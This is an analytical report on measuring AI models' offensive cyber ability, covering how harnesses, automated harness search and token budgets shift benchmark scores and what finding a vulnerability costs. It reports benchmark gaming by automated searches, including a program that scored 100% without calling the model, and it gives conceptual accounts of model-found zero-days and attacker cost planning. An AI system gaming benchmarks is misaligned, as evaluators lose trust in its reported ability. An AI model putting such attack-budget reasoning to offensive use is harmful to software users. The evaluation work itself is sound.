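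Liu and colleagues motivate this work by reporting that, with the model held fixed, scores on TerminalBench-2 range from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. TerminalBench-2 consists of 89 long command-line tasks and is not specifically a security benchmark. The range is also much wider than the differences among good harnesses. In *Vulnerability Discovery on TerminalBench 2 snapshot 2026-04-17*, a leaderboard snapshot from April 2026 compiled by Wizwand, the ten best harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 65.6% and 84.3%.

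AgentFlow, which had the top score, started its search from a harness that scored 35.2% and reached 84.3%. According to the *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), infrastructure changes added 28.8 points, specialized agents 15.8, and combining several agents 4.5. When Liu and colleagues prevented the search from changing the prompts, the final score was only 51.8%. It was 71.9% with the tools fixed and 76.4% with the connections between agents fixed. So prompts mattered most and the multi-agent structure least. The failure of the two security prompts on the XBOW benchmark therefore shows only that those two were worse than Codex's default, not that prompts are unimportant.

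AgentFlow also found ten zero-days in Google Chrome using Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, which is meant to confine malicious code. This is impressive for a model that was not among the strongest, but Riegler and colleagues note that the search ran for seven days on a cluster of 192 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. Crediting the harness with the ten bugs would require testing a plain Kimi agent with the same source code, sanitizers and computing power.

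An automated search can also learn the quirks of its benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, propose a way to split a harness's gain into three parts. Let *H*<sub>0</sub> be the original harness and *H* the improved one. They build a version of *H*<sub>0</sub> that uses as much computing power as *H*, for instance by trying each task ten times. They also build a version of *H* without any shortcuts that work only on that benchmark. Then

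- overfitting = *S*(*H*) − *S*(*H* without shortcuts)
- extra computing = *S*(*H*<sub>0</sub> with matched computing) − *S*(*H*<sub>0</sub>)
- remainder = *S*(*H* without shortcuts) − *S*(*H*<sub>0</sub> with matched computing).

The three add up to the total gain. The remainder is an upper bound on real improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed.

Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and search method that showed clear gains, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. In one case, the search produced a 503-line program that scored 100% on simulated household tasks without calling the model. In two of the coding experiments, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting or effect of extra computing, yet the improved harness still did worse than the original on new tasks.

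None of these experiments involved security, and most used fairly small models, so the percentages may not carry over to systems like AgentFlow. But the test would suit security systems well. For MAPTA, that would mean giving plain Codex the same budget and checking MAPTA's code for features that help only on the XBOW benchmark.

Gains from other searches have carried over better to new tasks. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-5.4-mini fixed and tested its improved harnesses on tasks from six general benchmarks that were not used in the search. The average score rose from 58.6% to 69.5%. Codex, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64.8% with the same model, which accounts for more than half of the 10.9-point gain. Higher spending doesn't explain the remaining 4.7 points, because the new harnesses cost less than half as much to run as Codex.

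*DarwinX* (2026) describes a similar search with GPT-5.5 on a later version of TerminalBench. The new harness scored 83.2%, while a neutral harness with a higher reasoning setting scored 78.0%. The new harness used about four times as many tokens as before on the six tasks it newly solved, and hardly any extra on tasks already solved. The effects of engineering and computing power are hard to separate here, because the harness improved results by using more tokens where they helped.

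*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applies automated search to vulnerability detection. The model sees one function at a time and judges whether that function is vulnerable. Each vulnerable function is paired with its patched version, and the model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so a model that calls everything vulnerable gets no credit. The search starts with a 151-line harness that tells the model how to reason about the code, then rewrites the harness using results from 202 practice pairs.

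On 430 new pairs, the best harnesses raised scores by 5.6 to 25.8 points, depending on the model. They also helped models that were not used in the search. A harness developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised Opus 5's score by 14.7 points. These results are good evidence that the gains were not just due to overfitting.

The scores were still low. GPT-4o went from 71 correct pairs to 100, or 23% of pairs, while a coin flip for each function would get about 25% of pairs right. Opus 5 reached roughly 35%. The new harnesses also flagged fewer functions. With GPT-4o, the share of patched functions wrongly flagged fell from 54% to 33%, but the share of vulnerable functions caught also fell, from 57% to 43%. Unlike in a cyber reasoning system, the models could not run the code or read the rest of the project, so the low scores probably reflect this restricted setup more than what the models can find.

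### Better engineering or a better model

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimates how much of the variation on two public leaderboards comes from the model and how much from the harness. Most models on these leaderboards appear in only one harness, which makes the two effects hard to separate, so the paper looks at the parts where several models ran in several harnesses.

| Benchmark | Share due to the model | Share due to the harness | Share due to the particular pairing |
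|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in Python projects) | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| TerminalBench-2 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The estimates are imprecise, and for SWE-bench Verified the harness's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. In some cases, the pairing of model and harness also matters. One company's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best score, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% with two other harnesses.

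Bulut's shares describe variation across the whole SWE-bench leaderboard. The model explains most of that variation because the leaderboard covers three years of submissions, including some very weak models. If every model on it were equally good, nearly all the variation would come from the harness. The shares therefore don't limit how much a better harness could add to one particular model, and they don't contradict AgentFlow's range of 20% to 80% on the same benchmark.

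Much of the disagreement about how much harnesses add comes from comparing them with different baselines. AgentFlow scored 49 points higher than the poor harness it started from, but only 2.9 points higher than the next-best harness for the same model. On the XBOW benchmark, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 beat a good coding agent by 5 to 10 points. Published assessments that use a poor harness could therefore miss a lot of capability, but a developer might recover most of it by switching to a good coding agent, without building a system like Atlantis.

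Stronger models may also need less help from the harness. *Cochise* (2026) notes that in research on autonomous penetration testing, simpler harnesses with more capable models gradually replaced the complex early designs. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites a finding that the strongest models gain less from harness improvements than mid-level ones. The smaller residual with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5 fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence because MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 are different systems.

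In APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of the IronCurtain security framework reports finding new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the downloadable GLM 5.1, and argues that the ability lies in the harness as well as in the most advanced models. The results show that finding zero-days didn't require the strongest model available, but they don't establish that the harness was necessary, because all three models might have found some of the same bugs in a plain coding agent.

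For contained tasks with a clear finish, such as those in the XBOW benchmark, the evidence suggests that the model contributes more than the system built around it. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 added more points than MAPTA did, and a second attempt added about as many. Engineering may matter more in long searches that produce many doubtful leads. ARTEMIS, for example, seemed to help GPT-5 on a real network but not on CyBench. According to the *Daily Scholar Papers Report*, AnyPoC, a system that tries to prove suspected bugs by triggering them, produced 1.3 times as many valid proofs as Claude Code and Codex and rejected 9.8 times as many false reports. Rejecting false reports doesn't raise the score on a test that supplies one known bug at a time, but it can save days of work for someone searching a codebase the size of Chrome's.

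## How larger compute budgets change the measured score

Plain Codex overtook MAPTA's published score on XBOW's public benchmark after a second pass, which cost about $28 more and required no security engineering. Engineered systems often have better tools and bigger budgets than published tests, and the budget is the easiest part to copy for an attacker with money but little skill. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) recommends planning for a near future in which an attacking group is limited by its "token throughput over time" rather than by the number of hackers it employs.

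A large budget needs a harness that can handle very long conversations. The usual method is *compaction*, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used the default version in Inspect, an open-source evaluation program, and triggered it whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. This version is a general feature that contains no security knowledge.

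### Longer runs and more runs

Evaluators can use extra tokens in two ways. A larger *serial budget* lets a single attempt run longer, so the model can finish a long chain of steps or recover from a mistake. A larger *parallel budget* allows more attempts, each made from scratch. Extra attempts help when a model sometimes starts with the wrong approach, but only if each attempt is long enough to make progress.

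When a run reaches its cap, evaluators normally record a failure, just as they do when a model gives up. But they know only that the model hadn't succeeded yet. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation, and it also occurs when a medical trial ends before some of the patients have recovered. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks in a suite run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the model solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

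The way a failed run ends suggests whether more tokens would have helped. McFadyen and colleagues tested models on TerminalBench, a command-line benchmark, and told them after each submission whether it was correct. About 39% of the failed runs ended because the model ran out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. In the other SWE-Bench Pro failures, the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer until the harness stopped it, so a higher token limit would have changed very little.

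Caps also tend to cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested model needed to solve it. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week-long task took billions. The relationship is loose, though. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks, which take experts more than eight hours each, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens.

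The score also depends on whether a fixed total budget goes to one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks outside security. On TerminalBench, the average score was 65.7% with one run of 10 million tokens and 72.0% with ten runs of 1 million tokens each, counting a task as solved if at least one run succeeded. Splitting the budget helped newer models less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison did not include AISI's cyber tasks, so the best split for hacking tasks could be different.

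### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep budgets small, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from errors, and soon stopped making progress. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this was changing. Each had run some of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025, with caps of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that evaluators typically allowed.

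About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining another 5.4 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that would require 200 million.

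The runs were still cheap. At AISI, the average run cost around $10 and none cost more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a government institute or an AI developer can easily afford.

McFadyen and colleagues later analyzed AISI's results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five attempts each. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, though by a lenient standard of at least one percentage point gained per tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models generally gained much more than older ones from the same increase. They solved harder tasks, succeeded more consistently, and needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. Because the data are AISI's own, the analysis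 adds detail to the same kind of evidence but does not independently confirm it.

The harness reported whether each submitted flag was correct. Real attackers often get similar feedback, because they can see whether an exploit has worked. But this feedback makes the results less relevant to searching for bugs in code that may not contain any.

AISI also couldn't measure precisely how much of the gain came from the models rather than the harness. It attributes at least part of the gain to the models because newer ones gained more in the same type of harness. On AISI's simulated networks, too, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million brought gains of up to 59%, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

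### Time horizons depend on the cap

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given probability. AISI mostly uses 80%. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens for these estimates so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that the cap understates what the models can do.

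In the July follow-up, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon at an 80% success rate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models at the time, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Another group, Lyptus Research, found a similar effect at a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

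| Model | Increase in budget | Time horizon | Increase in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model (AISI, 80% success) | 20 times | About 40 minutes to 4 hours | About 6 times |
| Best models in mid-2026 (AISI, 80% success) | 20 times | About 2 to 14 hours | About 7 times |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus, 50% success) | 5 times | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 3.4 times |

The token cap also affects how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months. If the past year's models followed that trend, a 60% steeper one would mean doubling every 2.9 months. The trend is steeper at the larger cap because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a small cap understates their ability more.

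The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the others. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took an expert 12 hours, only six tasks took eight hours or more, and many of the times were experts' guesses. AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14 hours must be an extrapolation. Larger budgets clearly raise the measured time horizon, but the exact size of the increase for frontier models is uncertain.

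### Cost per success

A low success rate can make an attack look harder than it is. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore recommends also reporting the *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. On one of its cryptography challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224 on average. On a harder challenge, which involved exploiting a known flaw and moving between machines, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success.

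Successful runs on the harder challenge cost $7.15 on average, because a run stops when the model reaches the goal. Most of the $965 therefore went to failed runs that continued toward the 1,000-turn limit. A lower limit might have greatly reduced the cost per success. But the 4.16% success rate could come from a single success in 24 runs, which would make both dollar figures very rough.

When the token cap is very low, almost no run succeeds, so the cost per success is high. Raising the cap produces more successes and lowers that cost. Past a certain point, most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong, and the cost rises again. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their difficult tasks.

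In an invented example, an evaluator runs a model 100 times on one hard task, with tokens priced at $0.20 per million. Two runs succeed after 5 million tokens, six more after 10 million, six more after 20 million, and six more after 40 million. The evaluator can then work out the success rate under a cap of 5, 10, 20 or 40 million tokens per run.

| Cap per run | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success | Chance of a success from 40 million tokens |
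|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 | $100 | $50.00 | 15% (eight runs) |
| 10 million | 8 | $198 | $24.75 | 28% (four runs) |
| 20 million | 14 | $382 | $27.29 | 26% (two runs) |
| 40 million | 20 | $726 | $36.30 | 20% (one run) |

With a cap of 10 million tokens, for example, the two early successes use 5 million each and the other 98 runs use 10 million each. The total is 990 million tokens, which cost $198, or $24.75 for each of the eight successes. An attacker who can keep trying would do best with this cap, because 40 million tokens give a 28% chance of success when split into four runs and only 20% when used in one (last column).

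AISI suggests that evaluators use the lowest point of this curve to choose a budget, so that they can see what a model can do without overspending. That point gives a good estimate of what an attack would cost, but it underestimates the model's highest success rate. In the example, the success rate is 8% with the budget at that point, while at 40 million tokens it is 20% and still rising.

This follows from equal gains per doubling. Suppose the success rate at budget *b* is *a* ln(*b*/*b*<sub>0</sub>), where *b*<sub>0</sub> is the budget at which the model first starts to succeed and *a* sets how fast the rate rises. If most runs fail and use their whole budget, the cost per success is proportional to

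*b* / ln(*b*/*b*<sub>0</sub>).

The expected compute per success is smallest when ln(*b*/*b*<sub>0</sub>) = 1, which puts the budget *b* at about 2.7 times *b*<sub>0</sub>, the budget at which the task first becomes solvable. This holds however much the success rate rises at larger budgets, so an evaluator who wants to know the limit of a model's ability has to test well beyond the most efficient budget.

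Cost per success is also less useful when failed attempts have consequences. An attacker who risks alerting defenders may get only one or two tries, so the success rate matters more than the price. And if a model never succeeds, there is no cost per success to report. Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluators spent before stopping, because failure after spending $10,000 on a task is much stronger evidence of inability than failure after spending $2.

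### When a larger budget buys little

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested how much budget mattered by rescoring the logs of finished runs. They ran several models on 39 CyBench challenges, three times each, mostly with a cap of $2.10 per run. They then counted a run as failed if it had spent more than $0.80 before succeeding. The agents did not know their budgets, so they should have acted much the same under a real $0.80 cap. Rescoring also avoids the random variation between two separate sets of runs.

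| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved in the full run | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved nearly everything for under $0.80. The zero for DeepSeek v4 Pro is not evidence of a plateau, because its original cap was $0.75 and the replay had nothing to remove. A replay can show the effect of a lower cap than the evaluators originally used, but not the effect of a higher one.

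DeepSeek v4 Flash also fits the pattern in the invented example. Its 117 runs cost $30.43 under the lower cap and $48.88 in full, or about $0.34 and $0.48 per successful run. Kassianik and colleagues give figures three times as high, apparently because they divide the cost of all three passes by the number of challenges solved per pass. The 12 extra successes cost about $1.54 each, so the cost per success was already rising when the success rate could still increase by at least ten points.

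A larger budget made almost no difference to DeepSeek v4 Flash's score on defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues had models investigate a simulated security incident by searching its logs. Doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek's score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within chance. The researchers suggest that the extra money often paid for more searches after the model had missed the important evidence.

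The benefit of extra tokens also varies outside security. McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised the SWE-Bench Pro score by just 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, scores were hardly better with 10 million tokens than with 16,000. On difficult mathematics problems, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off earlier than the newer ones. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. This would explain why they help so much on hacking tasks. It also suggests that the gains will be smaller when the model has no such check, as when judging whether a suspicious piece of code is really a flaw.

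### How much of a system's lead could be budget

On small, self-contained tasks, a larger budget alone could probably make up the lead of a typical engineered system. The second Codex pass on the XBOW benchmark added 10.6 points for twice the money, and in the CyBench replays, the three models with room to improve gained 2 to 14 points per doubling. One or two doublings might therefore close the 5-to-10-point gaps between Codex and the two security systems.

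If a larger budget closes the gap between two systems, that doesn't prove that a difference in spending caused the gap. MAPTA's reported cost per task was lower than Codex's, so its lead must have come from something else, possibly a design that reaches the same score for less money.

Studies of multi-agent systems outside security also suggest that budget accounts for some of the apparent benefit of coordination. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same number of thinking tokens. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team of agents only tied with a single agent despite having two to three times as much compute. Within security, *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) found that single-agent penetration-testing systems could outperform most multi-agent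 ones on capture-the-flag tasks. These tasks are short, though, so a coordinator has little to add, as with ARTEMIS on CyBench.

Budget explains much less of Anthropic's source-code result, in which coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities and separate agents found 21 with about a quarter of the tokens. If the separate agents' findings had grown in proportion to their tokens, they would have found about 87 with the larger budget, and the increase would account for roughly a quarter of the difference. This estimate is generous to budget because gains usually shrink as budgets grow. The rest of the difference came from coordination or from the separate agents' narrower search instructions.

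Comparisons with published scores are often impossible because the sources don't report the budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of benchmark results and found that 42 (69%) gave no token limit. *CT0* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 system cards also omit the token and turn limits behind their pass@12 scores.

Plain-agent results for the AI Cyber Challenge are not known, although the budgets are. Atlantis spent about $29,400 on models in the final, or $555 for each of the 53 projects. That would pay for about 55 runs per project at AISI's average of $10 per run. If a plain agent had a 5% chance of finding a particular bug in each run, 55 independent runs would have a 94% chance of finding it. If it had no chance, for example because the bug needed an input that only a fuzzer was likely to hit, extra runs would not help. Atlantis also spent more on cloud machines than on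 models, mostly to run conventional tools, and a larger token budget can't directly replace those tools.

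## What it costs to find one vulnerability

The seven systems in DARPA's final spent about $359,000 on computing and found 54 planted bugs, or roughly $6,600 per bug. For the same competition, DARPA advertised a cost of about $152 per task. When Anthropic searched the OpenBSD operating system for bugs, the run that found the most serious one cost less than $50, but the whole search cost nearly $20,000. These figures differ mainly because each comes from dividing a different sum of money by a different count.

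### Spending in the AI Cyber Challenge

Trail of Bits published each team's spending in the final and worked out the cost per competition point.

| System | Total spending | Share spent on models | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $103,300 | 28% | $263 |
| Buttercup | $39,600 | 53% | $181 |
| RoboDuck | $31,800 | 36% | $151 |
| FuzzingBrain | $75,400 | 16% | $490 |
| Artiphishell | $57,800 | 5% | $425 |
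| BugBuster | $39,800 | 3% | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $7,700 | 8% | $806 |

Trail of Bits gives Lacrosse's total as $7,200, but Lacrosse's cloud and model spending add up to about $7,700, which raises its cost per point from $751 to $806. The seven totals come to about $355,000. Carney gives $359,000, including $82,000 for models, and nearly all of the difference between the two figures is in model spending.

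Cost per point is a poor measure of the cost of finding a bug, because points also depended on patches, speed and linking proofs to patches. RoboDuck and Buttercup look cheapest, but both stopped submitting partway through the final, so they probably stopped spending too.

Dividing by bugs is more informative, although there are several ways to do it.

| Spending | Divided by | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
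| All seven systems, $359,000 | 54 planted bugs found | $6,600 |
| All seven systems, $359,000 | 54 planted bugs and 25 zero-days | $4,500 |
| All seven systems, $359,000 | 43 planted bugs patched | $8,300 |
| All seven systems, $359,000 | 22 planted bugs that the reference fuzzer missed | $16,300 |
| Models only, $82,000 | 54 planted bugs found | $1,500 |
| Atlantis alone, $103,300 | 43 vulnerabilities it could try to patch | $2,400 |
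| Buttercup alone, $39,600 | 28 vulnerabilities it found | $1,400 |

The combined figure of $6,600 is higher than the figures for Atlantis and Buttercup because it often includes the cost of several systems finding the same bug. A software maintainer would probably run one system, which would cost less per bug but find fewer bugs.

All these totals include the cost of patching. Atlantis planned to spend about a quarter of its $50,000 model budget on patches and nearly all the rest on finding bugs, according to Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure*. The teams also had little reason to save money, because sponsors donated the credits. Team Atlanta lists maximizing its use of cloud and model credits as a design goal. The systems might have found many of the same bugs for less.

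Some of the bugs were very cheap to find. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, the fuzzing runs by Zhang and colleagues cost about $445, or $13 for each of the 34 planted bugs they found. A real search would cost more, because they fuzzed only the targets that could reach planted bugs. But the figure shows how much an average cost depends on the mix of easy and hard bugs.

### The $152 figure

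Carney's slides give the $152 as the "cost per task success" and list four kinds of success: a proof, a patch, a judgment on a static-analysis warning, or a set of linked findings. DARPA's announcement gives it as the average cost "per competition task". In a conversation DARPA published, Kathleen Fisher calls it the cost "per successful task". None of these sources shows how the figure was calculated.

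If DARPA divided the full $359,000 by the number of successes, it must have counted about 2,360. Zhang and colleagues count about 590 submissions, excluding duplicates, which would make the cost about $608 each.

Duplicates could explain the gap. Lacrosse proved a single bug at least 1,200 times, and counting each proof as a success would bring the total to about 1,800. Duplicates from the other six systems might account for the rest. If so, the cost looks low partly because the systems proved the same bugs repeatedly.

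DARPA may instead have counted only model spending. Dividing $82,000 by $152 gives about 540 successes, close to 590. But this would leave out more than three-quarters of the money. The match would also be poor if the 590 include wrong submissions, since fewer than half of RoboDuck's were correct.

The word "task" is also ambiguous. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) uses it for what the competition's software sends to the systems. By that definition, sending 53 projects to seven systems makes 371 tasks, at about $968 each.

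No published source appears to explain the figure. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* includes the software that computed the scores from the competition's event logs, so an outsider may be able to work out the explanation.

DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. This comparison is misleading whatever the $152 covers, because a bounty usually pays for a new flaw in real software, while a success in the final could be a correct judgment on one warning. The $6,600 per bug is fairer to compare with a bounty, although it mostly reflects planted bugs, many of which an ordinary fuzzer could find.

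### Anthropic's search with Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic searched widely used software for vulnerabilities with a much simpler setup, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran Claude Code with Mythos Preview in a container that was cut off from the internet and held the program and its source code. A one-paragraph prompt essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs, and used a debugger or added its own test code when needed. It finished with either a bug report with a proof or a statement that it had found nothing.

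The researchers added three simple steps to this plain agent. A model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the search started with the highest-rated files. Each agent focused on a different file, so hundreds of agents wouldn't all find the same bug. Finally, another agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious bug they found was 27 years old. When another machine acknowledged receiving a range of data, OpenBSD checked the end of that range but not the start. An attacker could send a start value extreme enough to overflow a calculation, which made OpenBSD try to write to memory address zero and crash. The attack worked on any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, the protocol that carries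 most internet traffic.

The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search cost nearly $20,000, which is the cost of finding this bug if no other finding mattered. The search also produced several dozen other findings, and if that means 35 to 60, the average cost was roughly $330 to $560 per finding.

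Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library for processing audio and video, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. One bug had been there for 16 years, even though FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Fuzzing, which here means making random changes to ordinary files, was very unlikely to trigger the bug because it requires a video frame with 65,536 separate slices, and normal video uses only a handful. Carlini and colleagues don't consider this bug critical, since it would be hard to exploit.

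They also ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel and found memory errors. They give no cost for this search, but at the OpenBSD rate, each thousand scans would have cost up to $20,000.

These searches are good evidence that running a model many times, with very little engineering, can reveal capability that smaller tests miss. They didn't use a large coordinator, a collection of specialized agents or a permanent fuzzing cluster. Anthropic's regular internal benchmark makes one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, or seven runs per project on average. Seven runs on OpenBSD would probably have missed the 27-year-old bug.

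The size of the headroom is unknown. Measuring it would require counting the findings from, for example, the first ten runs. The extra runs also covered more files, so they were not just repeated attempts at one task. An engineered system using the same model might have found more if $20,000 had been spent running it on the same version of OpenBSD, but nobody has tried this.

### The arithmetic of rare successes

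Suppose each run costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular bug. The chance that at least one of *k* independent runs finds it is 1 − 0.999<sup>*k*</sup>, by the pass@k formula.

| Runs | Cost | Chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $60 | 0.3% |
| 10 | $200 | 1.0% |
| 100 | $2,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% |

An evaluator who makes ten attempts would have about a 1% chance of finding the bug and would normally record a failure. With the same model and harness, someone who pays for 1,000 attempts would more likely than not find it.

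The 1 in 1,000 chance is an assumption that the OpenBSD search can't confirm. One success in 1,000 independent runs is compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 180 and 1 in 40,000 (a 95% interval). The runs also focused on different files. An agent that started with the right file may have had a good chance of noticing the bug, while most others had almost none. If so, an evaluator who pointed the model at that file might have needed only a few attempts, and most of the $20,000 was spent on finding the right file.

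A codebase can also contain many bugs that are each hard to find. If it has 50, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being found per run, ten runs have a 39% chance of finding at least one, and 1,000 runs find 32 of them on average. A ten-run test would often find a bug, but would give little idea of how many a large search could find.

The cost per new bug also rises during a search, because later runs more often find bugs that earlier runs already found. In this example, the first 1,000 runs cost about $625 per bug. The next 1,000 would find about 12 more, at roughly $1,700 each. The early cost per bug therefore understates the cost of finding the remaining ones.

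### What evaluation runs cost

Finding a vulnerability looks much cheaper in published tests. Wizwand's *Vulnerability Exploitation on XBOW (full)* lists MAPTA at about $0.27 per solved task on XBOW's public benchmark and another system, AWE, at $0.11. But each task is a small web application with a planted flaw, so the systems never spent money searching code that had none.

Quesma publishes costs for a benchmark on detecting backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. It calculates the median cost of each task from successful runs only. One task with a 3% success rate has a median cost of $1.04. If failed runs cost about the same, a tester would spend around $35 per success. The two tasks that no run solved have no listed cost, though the failed attempts still cost money.

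*BountyBench* (2025) measures the value of the bugs instead. It uses 40 real vulnerabilities that earned bounties from $10 to $30,485, and gives each agent up to three attempts. Codex with OpenAI's o3 was one of the best performers at finding vulnerabilities, succeeding on 12.5% of the tasks. Those five bugs had earned $3,720 in bounties. Because the bounties vary so much, an agent that finds one valuable bug can score higher in dollars than one that finds ten minor ones.

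Three attempts may be enough to compare models on bugs they find fairly often. But at the assumed chance of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, three attempts would find a bug only 0.3% of the time, so a test like this can't show what a large search would find.

### Building, checking and failed searches

The spending figures for the final exclude almost all of the cost of building the systems. Each finalist received $2 million to prepare, about 50 times what Buttercup spent in the final. The BugBuster team worked 25,000 hours, which would cost $2.5 million at an assumed $100 an hour. The prize pool for both rounds was $30.5 million, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

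Much of this work went into testing. Team Atlanta prepared more than 50 practice projects and ran four internal rounds in addition to the three official ones. A few hours before the deadline, the team still found a bug that stopped Atlantis from writing any patches. To protect the fuzz targets, Atlantis blocked edits to files with "fuzz" in their path, but the organizers' folder names all began with "ossfuzz".

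The building cost per bug depends on how often people use the system. If a system costs *F* to build, finds *N* bugs over its lifetime and costs *v* to run per bug found, the full cost per bug is *F*/*N* + *v*. With *F* at $2 million and *v* at Buttercup's $1,400, the full cost is about $73,000 for each of the 28 bugs it found in the final. If it found 1,000 bugs in total at the same running cost, the average would fall to $3,400.

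Anyone can now download the systems without paying to develop them, but connecting them to real software still takes work. DARPA and its partner agency ARPA-H offered each team another $200,000 to do it. By comparison, $2 million would pay for 100,000 runs at the OpenBSD search's price per run, though no model as strong as Mythos Preview was available when the teams were building their systems.

Checking the findings can cost far more than producing them. *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan* (Smith, 2026) relays an estimate from Contrast Security. In its example, scanning two million lines of code costs about $315 in tokens, and sorting through the results costs $128,000, or 1,280 hours of work at an assumed $100 an hour. Contrast sells security products, so it may have an interest in making scanners look expensive to use.

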